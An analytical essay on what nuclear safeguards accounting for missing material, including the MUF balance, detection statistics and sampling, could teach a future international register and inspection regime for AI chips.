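# Lost, failed and unreconciled AI chips: what nuclear accounting for missing material offers a compute regime

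## What material unaccounted for means in nuclear accounting

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount its staff find when they stop work and measure it. The term is used in nuclear safeguards, the audits and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member state without nuclear weapons accepts these checks on all the material in its peaceful nuclear activities.

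A regime for AI chips would face a similar problem. Advanced AI systems run on specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centers, and a government or treaty body that wanted to limit or monitor AI development could start with a list of those chips and their holders. Sooner or later an inspector would find fewer chips than were listed and have to decide what the gap meant. No treaty in force yet requires inspectors to do this for chips, but nuclear inspectors have faced such gaps for some sixty years. They have developed definitions and a statistical test, though they have long disagreed about how useful the test is. Most of this theory concerns powders and liquids, so parts of it may not apply to chips, which can be counted individually.

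### The balance equation

Nuclear accounts cover one "material balance area" at a time, which may be a whole plant or part of one, and run from one stocktaking to the next, commonly a year. In its *Safeguards Glossary* the IAEA (2022) writes the balance as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, which staff establish by counting, weighing or measuring. X is the total that came in, Y the total that went out, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present if every entry is correct. The PE of one period is the PB of the next.

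Suppose a small fuel plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium. During the year it receives 400 kg, ships 385 kg in finished fuel and discards 3 kg in measured waste. The book inventory is 120 + 400 − 385 − 3 = 132 kg. In December the staff stop the line, clean out the equipment, weigh and sample everything, and find 130.5 kg. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus this measured amount, or 1.5 kg. If they had found 133 kg, MUF would have been −1 kg, an apparent gain of plutonium.

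The decreases in Y include shipments, radioactive decay, measured waste, and any accidental losses or thefts the operator knows of. A loss that the operator has identified and declared is therefore subtracted from the book inventory and does not appear in MUF, which is only the difference that remains after the operator has recorded all known causes.

### Bulk material and sealed items

The IAEA glossary divides facilities into two kinds. In bulk handling facilities, the material is loose, in the form of gas, powder, solution or pellets. These include enrichment plants, fuel fabrication plants and reprocessing plants (which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium). In item facilities, such as fuel stores and most reactors, the material arrives and stays inside discrete objects. Inspectors count these objects, identify them and check that nobody has opened them.

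In a bulk plant, MUF is almost never zero, because every term of the balance is a measurement and every measurement has a slight error. Repeating measurements reduces random error but not systematic error, such as that from a badly calibrated scale.

Operators cannot weigh the powder that sticks to the inside of equipment and settles in cracks, or the solution that coats the walls of pipes. Accountants call this material hold-up. Operators mostly estimate it with models of the equipment, and some of it comes out only when they dismantle the plant. Waste is even harder to measure. The glossary lists the error that the IAEA expects when a plant closes its balance: 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing, but 4 per cent for a separate scrap store and 25 per cent for a waste store. American laboratories have worked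 on better instruments for waste drums, but *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that they still perform poorly on the dilute, contaminated and uneven material that waste streams typically contain.

At item facilities, by contrast, MUF should be zero. Any other value indicates a problem, perhaps only a bookkeeping mistake, that someone must investigate. The IAEA does not run its statistical evaluation of MUF there.

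AI chips resemble the second case. A chip is a discrete object that can carry a serial number, and an inspector either finds it or does not. If the list has 10,000 chips and the inspector finds 9,994, weighing error cannot explain the missing six. This makes a chip balance easier in one way, but the records can still contain mistakes, such as a wrongly copied number. A chip regime cannot simply borrow the allowance that inspectors make for measurement error in bulk plants, because the nuclear definition of measurement error excludes such mistakes.

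### The test, and where 3.3 comes from

Because a bulk plant will show some MUF even when no material has been diverted, inspectors need a way to judge whether a particular figure is suspiciously large. They start from sigma MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce in the balance, which they calculate by combining the errors of all four terms. They usually assume that in a plant with no losses, MUF would follow a normal distribution centred on zero with that standard deviation.

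The inspector then picks a threshold and raises an alarm when MUF exceeds it. Two probabilities describe how good the threshold is. The false alarm probability is the chance that measurement error alone pushes MUF over the threshold when nobody has removed any material. The detection probability is the chance that MUF exceeds the threshold after somebody has removed a stated amount. In the 1970s, an expert group that advises the IAEA drew up guidelines that called for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent with a false alarm probability of 5 per cent.

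With 5 per cent and 95 per cent the rest is a short derivation. In an honest plant, 5 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the threshold has to sit at

T = 1.645 × sigma MUF

Now suppose that a thief takes an amount M. The distribution keeps its width but its centre moves from zero to M. For 95 per cent of it to lie above the threshold, the threshold must sit 1.645 standard deviations below the new centre:

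T = M − 1.645 × sigma MUF

Setting the two equal gives M = 3.29 × sigma MUF, so sigma MUF must be no more than about 30 per cent of the amount the inspector wants to detect.

The multiplier depends only on the two probabilities, not on any property of nuclear material. The IAEA glossary's example of a false alarm probability is 1 per cent rather than 5, which raises the threshold to 2.33 standard deviations and the multiplier to about 4.

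The IAEA's unit for the amount an inspector should want to detect is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These figures include an allowance for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing, and some critics think they are far too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, repeats the council's earlier proposal to cut both by a factor of about eight. Detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium requires a sigma MUF below about 2.4 kg for the balance, and detecting a loss of 1 kg would require about 0.3 kg.

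### A large reprocessing plant

If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and balances its accounts once a year, with the 1 per cent error that the IAEA expects of reprocessing, its sigma MUF (the standard deviation of material unaccounted for) is 80 kg. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 3.3 × 80 kg, or about 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. For them to have the same chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, the plant would have to reduce its error to about 0.03 per cent.

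The alarm threshold is about 132 kg, half of the 264 kg figure, and a loss of 132 kg would raise the alarm half the time. The theft of a single significant quantity would raise it in about 6 per cent of cases, hardly more often than if nobody had taken anything.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group. The fullest account of it is in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, by the physicist Edwin Lyman (2005). According to Lyman, Miller estimated that the detectable loss at Japan's planned Rokkasho plant would be 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. His figure is a little below 264 kg because it implies a throughput nearer 7,500 kg. Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium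 plants. He thought this mattered because he regarded the goals as a fair standard of performance. In his view, the credibility of international inspection depended on them, as did the pressure on national authorities to keep accounts strict enough to deter thieves inside the plant.

By then the IAEA had more or less accepted the limits of measurement. It judged plants against a looser "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurement could achieve rather than on the amount of material needed for a bomb. Lyman reports that the term had disappeared from the inspection criteria by 1991. He writes that this could be seen as a tightening of standards or as a way of hiding an embarrassing number.

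James Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on safeguards for reprocessing, drew a different conclusion from the arithmetic than Miller did. He agreed that current practice was ineffective but thought the obstacles were mainly political. In Physics and Society (1990), he complained that the official goal of 250 kg for a large plant was based on late-1960s estimates of measurement capability, and that the agency had declined to update it for fear of penalising operators who measured well. He estimated that an error of 0.3 per cent was achievable, which would lower the goal to 75 kg. His complaint still has some force. The 2022 glossary gives the same 1 per cent and states that the values in the table date from the 1970s, so 264 kg reflects the official standard and perhaps not what the best plant can achieve. Even with a goal of 75 kg, nine bombs' worth of plutonium could go missing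 before a yearly balance would reliably reveal the loss.

Inspectors could instead lower the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. In the plant above, raising the chance of catching a 264 kg loss from 95 to 99 per cent with the same instruments would increase the false alarm rate from 5 to about 17 per cent. Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms interrupt production, and that operators who tire of them may ignore alarms or switch the system off, making detection worse. Lyman, writing alone nine years earlier, was less worried. He drew a comparison with airport security after the attacks of September 2001, where travellers had come to accept occasional false alarms as reasonable. The comparison seems weak, since a false alarm at an airport causes a delay of minutes, while one at a plutonium plant can require stopping the line and cleaning it out.

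### More frequent balances and cumulative MUF

A more promising fix is to close the books more often. The same plant handles about 160 kg in a week, and 1 per cent of that is 1.6 kg, so inspectors could detect a loss of about 5 kg if the error depended only on throughput. But a full stocktaking in a large plant takes about a week, as Kuperman and colleagues point out. Near-real-time accountancy avoids this by estimating how much material is in the process while the plant keeps running, using the volume and concentration of the liquid in the storage tanks between stages. These estimates also have errors. In Physics and Society, Lovett cites a calculation that, with the traditional 1 per cent error, such a system could detect a loss of 18 kg over a week or 24 kg over a year. He thought better measurement would bring this down to 8 kg.

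Even with weekly or monthly balances, a thief can take a little material in each period, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. He does not have to falsify the records. He can let the missing amount appear as MUF and count on sigma MUF being large enough to cover it.

The remedy for small, repeated losses that single-period tests tend to miss is cumulative MUF, the running sum of MUF over successive periods. Suppose a plant closes its balance every month with a sigma MUF of 2 kg, and somebody removes 1 kg a month. Each monthly test, at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, has about a 13 per cent chance of detecting the loss. Twelve such tests would probably detect it at least once, but they would also give an honest plant a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in the year. If the inspector raises the monthly threshold to bring the false alarm rate for the whole year back to 5 per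 cent, the chance of detecting the theft within the year drops to about 18 per cent.

Adding the twelve figures and testing the total once raises the chance of detection to about 53 per cent, with the same 5 per cent risk of a false alarm against an honest operator. The missing plutonium grows twelvefold, to 12 kg, but the random errors partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only by the square root of twelve, to about 7 kg. After three years, the chance of detection passes 90 per cent.

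That calculation treats the monthly errors as independent, which is not quite right. Each closing inventory is also the next opening inventory, so adding up the balances cancels every inventory except the first and last. If March's closing inventory is undercounted, March's MUF is too high and April's is too low by the same amount, so the error disappears from the cumulative figure. Systematic errors accumulate instead. A scale that reads wrong by the same amount every month adds that amount to the total every month, as the thief does. If all of the 2 kg were systematic error, adding up the months would not help the inspector.

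Hold-up can also make cumulative MUF climb steadily, even without theft, as happened at a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, where powder kept collecting in the equipment. A steady rise is therefore good evidence of a problem with the balance, but it does little to identify the cause.

The method is also slow. In the example, the thief has his 8 kg after eight months, and by then the cumulative test has about a 40 per cent chance of having caught him. The IAEA's goal for separated plutonium is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. Statisticians have looked for faster procedures, and Physics and Society describes one, Page's test, which looks for a change in the cumulative line's slope rather than at its height. With forty or fifty balances a year the test is extremely sensitive, and Lovett suspected that too much sensitivity might be its biggest fault.

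None of these tests helps much against an operator who falsifies the records. A plant that has lost 5 kg can report an extra 5 kg of waste, which returns MUF to zero. The IAEA glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners" when nobody has verified them, and lists measured waste as an example. The operator can also leave the books alone and claim that the plutonium is still in its containers. MUF then shows nothing missing, and only an inspector who measures the containers will discover the loss. A small MUF is therefore reassuring only to the extent that somebody has independently checked the numbers used to calculate it.

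### Seals and cameras

The IAEA has responded to the weakness of accounting by relying more on containment and surveillance, chiefly seals and cameras. A seal on a tank of plutonium solution shows whether anybody has opened it. A camera over the spent fuel pool records fuel leaving by the wrong route. Kuperman and colleagues say the IAEA came to rely more on these measures over the two decades before 2014, and they object to this. Seals and cameras cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant, with its mass of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. They think such devices can usefully complement better accounting but cannot replace it.

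Kuperman and colleagues are right on the narrow point, since a seal does not change sigma MUF. Miller's figure of 246 kg is the same with or without cameras. Seals and cameras give a separate reason to believe that nobody took anything, and the strength of that reason depends on how many exit routes they cover. Lovett observes that most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in buffer tanks at any given moment. This perhaps makes the case for seals a little stronger than Kuperman and colleagues allow, at least for tanks that stay closed for a while, though not for the pipework.

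Inspectors also look for nuclear activities outside declared plants. Since 1997 states have been able to sign an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. If the IAEA concludes that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may relax the accounting at some declared plants. This assumes that stolen material would need a secret facility to turn it into a weapon, and that inspectors would find the facility. Kuperman and colleagues doubt both that inspectors would find every such facility and that the material would stay in the country.

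These tools are much easier to apply to sealed items. A fuel assembly in a store has no pipework around it, and an inspector who has identified it and sealed the container can come back a year later and begin by checking the seal.

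## Setting up the balance for chips

The nuclear balance equation applies to chips almost unchanged, with counting in place of weighing and sampling. Plutonium accountants record grams without distinguishing one gram from another, but an inspector looking for a particular chip has to know what counts as one chip, how to recognise it, and where else it might legitimately be.

### What counts as one chip

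The word "chip" can refer to several nested objects. The die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. A manufacturer combines one or more dies with stacks of fast memory in a package and solders the package to a circuit board. Boards go into servers, often eight to a server, and servers go into racks. A register of dies would give odd totals, because Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, has one processor die in its package and the later B200 has two. A register of servers would be easier to check, but the count wouldn't change if a thief took the boards out of a server and left the box in the rack.

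The package is probably the best unit. It is the smallest of these objects that can do useful AI work once it has power and a host computer, and it normally stays in one piece until somebody destroys it. The ledger can record the package's board, server and rack as its location. From here on, "chip" means a package.

Makers usually print serial numbers on boards and servers. These are easy to read, but a thief can copy a label or move it to another board. Some chips also have an identity stored inside them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its hardware, describes the cryptographic keys that Nvidia fuses into each H100 at manufacture. An inspector can identify a chip by sending it a challenge that requires its key to answer, unless somebody has extracted the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements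 About AI Development*, think that existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. A state that had copied a missing chip's key could pass off another processor as the missing one.

Researchers are still working on better identifiers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) mentions engraving a code into the silicon during fabrication, or using a "physical unclonable function", a circuit that turns the random variations of each chip into a fingerprint. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also described how to add a physical mark cheaply without harming the chip as an open question. A chip that no longer powers up cannot respond to any electronic check, so inspectors would have to identify failed chips by their labels and marks, which are weaker evidence. Failed chips are also the ones that an operator has the best excuse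 to remove.

Repairs can separate a chip from the serial number on its board. If a technician replaces a faulty board, chip included, one chip has left and another has arrived, and the ledger needs an entry for each. If the technician moves a working package to a new board, the same chip now has a different board number. If the technician keeps the old board and replaces the package, the board's serial number still matches the register, so a count by board would not detect that the original chip is gone. The ledger therefore needs an identifier for the package as well as the board, and an entry whenever the pairing changes.

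Nuclear accountants have a similar procedure, which the IAEA calls rebatching. An operator who renames a batch or merges it into another reports the decrease under the old name and the matching increase under the new one at the same time. Batch names have to be unique only within one material balance area, but chips move between owners and countries, so their identifiers should be unique worldwide.

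### Where a chip may be

A chip that is not in its rack may be in a storeroom or on a lorry. Each chip should have exactly one state in the ledger at any time, and every change of state should require evidence. The following seven states would cover most of a chip's life.

| State | Meaning | Evidence | On the book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | Installed at the recorded address | Reading of the identifier | Yes |
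| Spare | Working but not installed | Recorded storage place | Yes |
| In transit | Between two sites | Shipping papers and a deadline | Yes, the sender's, until the recipient confirms |
| Under repair | With a repairer or the manufacturer | Repairer's confirmation, by identifier | Yes |
| Failed and held | Broken and awaiting destruction | Fault report and storage place | Yes |
| Destroyed | Physically beyond use | Certificate that names the chip | No |
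| Lost | Gone in a known event, such as a fire or theft | Dated report of the event | No, but on a permanent list |

Whether failed chips should stay on the book is debatable. In nuclear accounts, material that an operator considers unrecoverable for the time being can become "retained waste", which leaves the inventory although it remains on site and under safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would stop the training of the most powerful AI systems, is stricter. Its Article V counts broken and surplus chips as functional until the treaty body has certified their destruction. The stricter rule suits chips better, because a repairer may be able to revive a failed chip and because the only evidence of the failure at first is the operator's word.

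Transit needs a deadline, because otherwise an operator can keep a chip in transit indefinitely. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a system, without recommending it, in which data-center chips may be only at production sites, data centers, storage sites or sites that destroy chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. He adds that the system could require sites to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on, so that operators cannot always claim that the chip an inspector wants to see has just left. His list omits repair shops, so sending a chip to one for routine repair would be a violation unless the regime classed repair shops as storage or production sites.

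"Lost" is the state most open to abuse, because if an operator could use it for any chip he failed to find, every count would balance. The IAEA's nuclear ledger has a comparable entry, "other loss", for accidents and thefts. Its rule for unexpected gains suggests a safeguard. An operator may record unforeseen material as an "accidental gain", but not if his staff discover it while taking the physical inventory. A chip regime could apply the same rule to losses. A chip first found absent during a count would be recorded as missing, and the operator could not relabel it as lost without evidence of what happened to it.

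### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A data-center operator starts the year with 95,000 chips. During the year it receives 12,000, ships out 4,000 and destroys 3,000. The book inventory at the end of the year is 95,000 + 12,000 − 4,000 − 3,000 = 100,000. Suppose for simplicity that all of them are registered as on site.

Staff read the identifier of every chip they can find and match 99,850 of them to the 100,000 on the register, leaving 150 missing. They also find 65 chips that are not on the register. A nuclear accountant would subtract the total found, 99,915, from 100,000 and report a gap of 85, but the operator has 215 missing or unlisted chips to explain.

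| Step | Missing | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| After the count | 150 | 65 |
| 30 mistyped serial numbers corrected | 120 | 35 |
| 35 unrecorded replacements documented | 85 | 0 |
| 60 chips confirmed at repairers | 25 | 0 |

A mistyped serial number produces two anomalies. The register lists a chip that doesn't exist and so seems to be missing, and the real chip seems to be unlisted. An unrecorded replacement also produces two, because a technician has removed a listed chip and installed one that nobody entered. The replacement explains the new chip, but the old one is still missing until the operator can show where it went, for example with a receipt from the manufacturer that took it back.

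None of the 60 chips at repairers is paired with an unlisted chip. They left the building while the register still recorded them as in service, and the repairers have confirmed them by serial number. They stay on the book, and their state changes to "under repair".

After these corrections, the book still totals 100,000 chips, because 35 old ones were removed and 35 new ones were added. Of the 100,000, 99,915 are on site, 60 are at repairers, and 25 are unreconciled. Deciding whether 25 is suspicious requires a statistical test.

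The operator also has to decide what balance to open the next year with. In nuclear accounting, the new period opens with what the staff found, and the gap remains in the records only as a number. A chip regime can open the year with the 99,975 located chips and carry the other 25 forward on a separate list, by serial number, so that officials can recognise one if it turns up at a customs post three years later.

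### Why gains must not cancel losses

In the example, the net gap of 85 matches the number of chips still missing after the paired errors are removed. Netting gives the right count here only because every unlisted chip turned out to be the other half of a record error. If the operator had instead bought the 65 unlisted chips in secret and sold 150 listed ones, the net gap would still be 85. If he had bought 150 in secret and sold the same 150, the gap would be zero, and the accounts would balance while 150 registered chips were running elsewhere.

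Nuclear accountants can net apparent gains against apparent losses because a scale can err in either direction and grams of plutonium are interchangeable. Material unaccounted for (MUF), cumulative MUF and the cumulative shipper-receiver difference are therefore all algebraic sums. This reasoning does not apply to objects with serial numbers, such as chips. An extra chip in one rack is no evidence about a chip missing from another, and it may itself be part of an undeclared stock.

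A chip ledger should therefore total missing and unlisted chips separately. An unlisted chip may cancel a missing one only if a document connects the two, such as a corrected entry or a replacement order. The same should hold between sites and between years, so a surplus in Texas should not clear a shortage in Virginia unless the serial numbers show that these are the same chips. This rule creates more work for honest operators, who in the example must explain 215 anomalies where a nuclear accountant would have asked about 85 chips. But dropping it would be hard to justify, because identifiers are the main advantage chip accounting has over nuclear accounting.

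### Counting chips and weighting them

Reconciliation has to count whole chips, whatever their performance, but how much the 25 unreconciled chips matter depends on which chips they are. They would amount to 25 H100-equivalents if they were H100s, about 8 if they were older chips with a third of the performance, and more than 60 if they were newer chips with two and a half times the performance.

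The draft treaty uses both measures. It applies to any connected group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, but its register lists each chip by type and serial number. Twenty-five missing H100s would be enough to build a group that governments must declare under the treaty, but 25 of the older chips would not.

Inspectors should probably count chips to close the accounts, then weight them by computing power to judge how serious a gap is. If they balanced the books in H100-equivalents from the start, three unlisted old chips could hide the loss of one H100. Conversion rates also depend on the type of calculation, and officials may revise them. If the ledger records each chip's model, inspectors can recalculate the weighted total without another count. Nuclear operators similarly report both the total weight of uranium and the weight of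 the fissile isotopes in it.

### What existing proposals ask operators to declare

Nobody has a complete opening figure for the world's existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, not all of them known. Fewer chips have been traced to a location. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large ones. Even if the balance at declared sites were perfect, inspectors would learn nothing about chips that were never registered, because the balance counts only registered chips.

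New chips are easier to register, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a register that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction as feasible in the near term, and compares it with nuclear material accountancy. Under the plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), inspectors would compare the register with factory output logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large users. They could then check the receipts in the balance without visiting the server room. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) begins more modestly, with a log of transfers reported by producers and sellers, and treats identifiers for individual chips as a possible extension. Without those identifiers, officials could compare totals but could not match individual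 chips, so they would have to net surpluses against shortfalls.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a register of chip locations, and six include production tracking. The draft treaty has unusually precise rules for the register. Governments would submit the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where these exist, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and wait for approval.

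Baker would have states declare each chip's existence, location, specifications and unique identifier. Inspectors would then carry out two separate kinds of check. They would choose identifiers from the register and ask the operator to produce those chips, which would reveal any that are missing. They would also count the chips in server rooms and search the rest of the building for undeclared ones. These checks naturally give separate totals for missing and undeclared chips, although Baker does not discuss netting one against the other. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar mix of self-reported counts and physical checks on a random sample.

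*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes the closest copy of a nuclear accounting form. Nuclear operators send the IAEA a physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all the material at a facility. Krawec's equivalent is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", in which AI developers or data-center operators would list their chips along with processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. The report would cover only hardware "in use", which is too narrow for a balance because it would leave out spares and failed chips in storage, and an operator could remove a chip from the report by unplugging it.

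Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low, while Scher and Thiergart rate a chip register as highly feasible within a year. They disagree less than these ratings suggest, because Krawec is judging present conditions, in which no international body has the power to demand such reports. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments already have the political will, and ask whether the task is technically possible.

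These proposals contain much less about a listed chip that nobody can find. Baker explains how inspectors would notice its absence but not what should then happen to the entry. Scher and Thiergart warn that lost or stolen chips would be difficult to locate because from a distance they look like any other computer hardware. Krawec does not raise the question when discussing inventory reports. Article V of the draft treaty has no entry for lost chips, and under its rule on destruction, a chip that burned and left nothing to certify would presumably stay on the register as functional permanently.

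*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to the problem. It discusses adding secure processors to AI chips to verify what the chips are doing or block forbidden work. It warns that a government might let some of its chips "go missing" and send them to a secret data center while denying any knowledge of them. A footnote adds that the denial is plausible only if some chips really do go missing in ordinary business, so reducing the rate of such losses would largely remove the excuse. The paper doesn't estimate that rate.

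## Counting the chips on site and checking a sample

A chip register records where every chip should be, but someone still has to check that the chips are there. In nuclear safeguards, the operator's staff take a full inventory and inspectors check part of it. The same division of work would suit chips. Technicians at a data center with 100,000 chips know the building and can read every chip, while a visiting inspector has a few days and needs to know how many chips are enough to read.

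### Taking the inventory

A physical inventory describes a single moment. The operator has to choose a cut-off, say midnight on 31 December, and stop chips from moving until staff have finished reading them. Otherwise, a server moved between buildings during the inventory may be counted twice or not at all. The register must use the same cut-off. If a lorry unloads at eleven that night and a clerk enters the delivery the next day, its chips will appear in the count but not in the register.

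Freezing the inventory for a count is easier with chips than in a plutonium plant, because the chips can keep computing as long as they stay in place, and nobody has to clean out pipes. The freeze is also less critical for chips than for powder, because chips have serial numbers. If a chip is counted, moved and counted again, its number appears twice, unless somebody changed the label in between.

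Staff would probably start with electronic readings. A server's management software can read the serial number of each installed chip, which takes minutes and produces a list of every chip that is switched on. Staff then have to look by hand for the chips that are on the register but not on that list. Such a chip may be a spare on a shelf, a failed chip in a bin, part of a server that a technician has switched off, or gone from the site.

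The operator in the earlier example had 100,000 chips on the register and at first could not find 150 of them. Suppose 97,000 respond to an electronic check. Staff search storerooms, workbenches, loading bays and unpowered servers for the other 3,000, and find 2,850. The missing 150 are 0.15 per cent of the chips on the register but 5 per cent of those that did not respond.

Searching by hand is slow. A heat sink or cooling plate covers the chip package, so staff normally read the number on the board instead, and they may have to open the server to do that. They can plug a working spare into a test machine and query it. Unlisted chips without power are the hardest to find because the register has no location for them, so staff have to open every cupboard and crate.

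### What each reading proves

A label identifies the object it is attached to, usually a casing or a board, but does not show that the right chip, or any chip, is inside. Labels are also easy to replace. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* mentions a smuggling ring in Texas that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on shipments with those of a fake company.

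A serial number reported by the operator's software is somewhat better evidence than one on a sticker, since the software normally reads it from the chip. But the operator controls the server that passes the number on, and could alter the software to report a chip that left the site months ago.

A response that the chip signs with its built-in key is much harder to fake. The inspector's computer sends a new random number each time, so the operator cannot replay an old answer. The computer then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. A valid signature shows that a chip holding that key was working a moment ago.

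A correct answer to the challenge does not show where the chip was. The operator could forward the challenge over the network to a chip in another city and return its answer. An inspector standing at the rack can guard against this by disconnecting the server from the outside network and repeating the challenge. He also has to trust that nobody has extracted the chip's key. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that determined states could circumvent checks built into chips until researchers have made substantial progress on their security.

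An inspector checking a failed chip can open the casing and see that there is a package on the board. But the chip cannot respond to queries, so he cannot easily confirm that it is the one listed in the register.

### How many chips to read

Suppose that a register lists N chips, that d of them are absent, and that the inspector picks n at random and asks to see them. Each absent chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping it. The chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. If β is the chance of missing them all that the inspector is willing to accept, setting the two equal gives

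n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The exact answer is slightly smaller, because the inspector never picks the same chip twice. For a register of 100,000 chips and a β of 5 per cent, which means a detection probability of 95 per cent, the formula gives these samples:

| Absent chips (d) | Share of the register | Chips to read (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 299 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 25,900 |
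| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

Sampling is much better at detecting large losses than small ones. As long as the sample is a small part of the register, the number of readings needed for 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3N/d, where N is the number of chips on the register and d is the number missing. A tenfold smaller loss therefore needs about ten times as many readings. To be 95 per cent sure of catching a single missing chip, the inspector would have to read nearly every chip.

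The regime has to set its goal quantity, the number of missing chips it aims to detect, before it can estimate how long an inspection will take. If the goal is a percentage, the size of the register hardly matters, and detecting the loss of 1 per cent of the chips takes about 299 readings even in a register of a million. If the goal is a fixed number, the work grows with the register, and detecting the loss of 1,000 chips from a million takes about 2,990 readings. Seventeen missing H100s would exceed the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, and detecting their loss from a register of 100,000 chips would take about 16,200 readings.

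These figures hold only if the operator cannot predict the sample. The inspector should draw it after the freeze, from a list the operator has handed over and can no longer edit.

The inspector should also wait until the operator has finished his own count. The operator in the example may have been honest, but he was missing 150 chips at the first count, and a sample of 299 from the uncorrected register would include at least one of them about 36 per cent of the time. It makes more sense to sample the chips that the operator says he has found. An absence there would contradict what he has just told the inspector, unlike the absence of a chip he has already reported missing.

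This sample can reveal only missing chips. To look for unlisted ones, the inspector can pick random positions in the server hall and check whether the register lists the chip in each. The same formula applies, with N as the number of positions. But this check does not cover a room that the inspector has never seen.

### When whole racks disappear

The formula treats each missing chip as escaping the sample independently, but thieves may take chips together. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 chips wired together as one machine, and a thief who wants a working system may well take the whole rack.

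A register of 100,000 chips fills 1,389 such racks, and 1,000 chips fill about 14. The inspector can apply the same formula to racks instead of chips. With N = 1,389, d = 14 and β = 5 per cent, he needs to visit about 267 racks, nearly a fifth of them. One signed response from each is enough to show that the rack is still there.

If a thief takes whole racks, the inspector gains nothing by reading all 72 chips in each rack he samples, because a response from one chip already shows that the rack is there. Reading them all would give him 19,224 readings, and under the formula for individual chips, a sample of that size has a 95 per cent chance of catching a loss of just 14 chips. But his actual chance depends on how many racks the thief took chips from. It is 95 per cent whether 14 racks have each lost one chip or have gone completely. If a single rack of 72 chips has gone, it is only 19 per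 cent.

Reading every chip in the selected racks does help when a thief takes a few chips from many racks. If 1,000 racks had lost one chip each, an inspector who read every chip in three racks would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding a gap. A thief who knew inspectors worked this way would take whole racks instead.

The inspector should probably visit many racks and read one or two random chips in each. This adds little walking, because a random sample of 299 individual chips would already take him to about 269 racks. He can also walk the whole hall and check that all 1,389 racks are standing, since an empty space on the floor is easy to see. The thief would then have to leave something in place of a stolen rack, and the signed responses are meant to expose a rack with nothing useful inside.

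### Remote counting in late 2026

An inspector who could challenge every chip over the internet would not need a sample. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already does part of this. The customer installs a small program on each server that sends inventory and health data to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's introduction to the service, the program also collects signed measurements from the chips, daily or on demand, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

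On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, the cloud companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use the tool, which had been optional. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, will use the records in its audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties are.

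The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist. The new rule will increase the number of chips covered, but it does not apply to data centers inside the United States, or to foreign companies and governments that run their own chips and do not rent them out.

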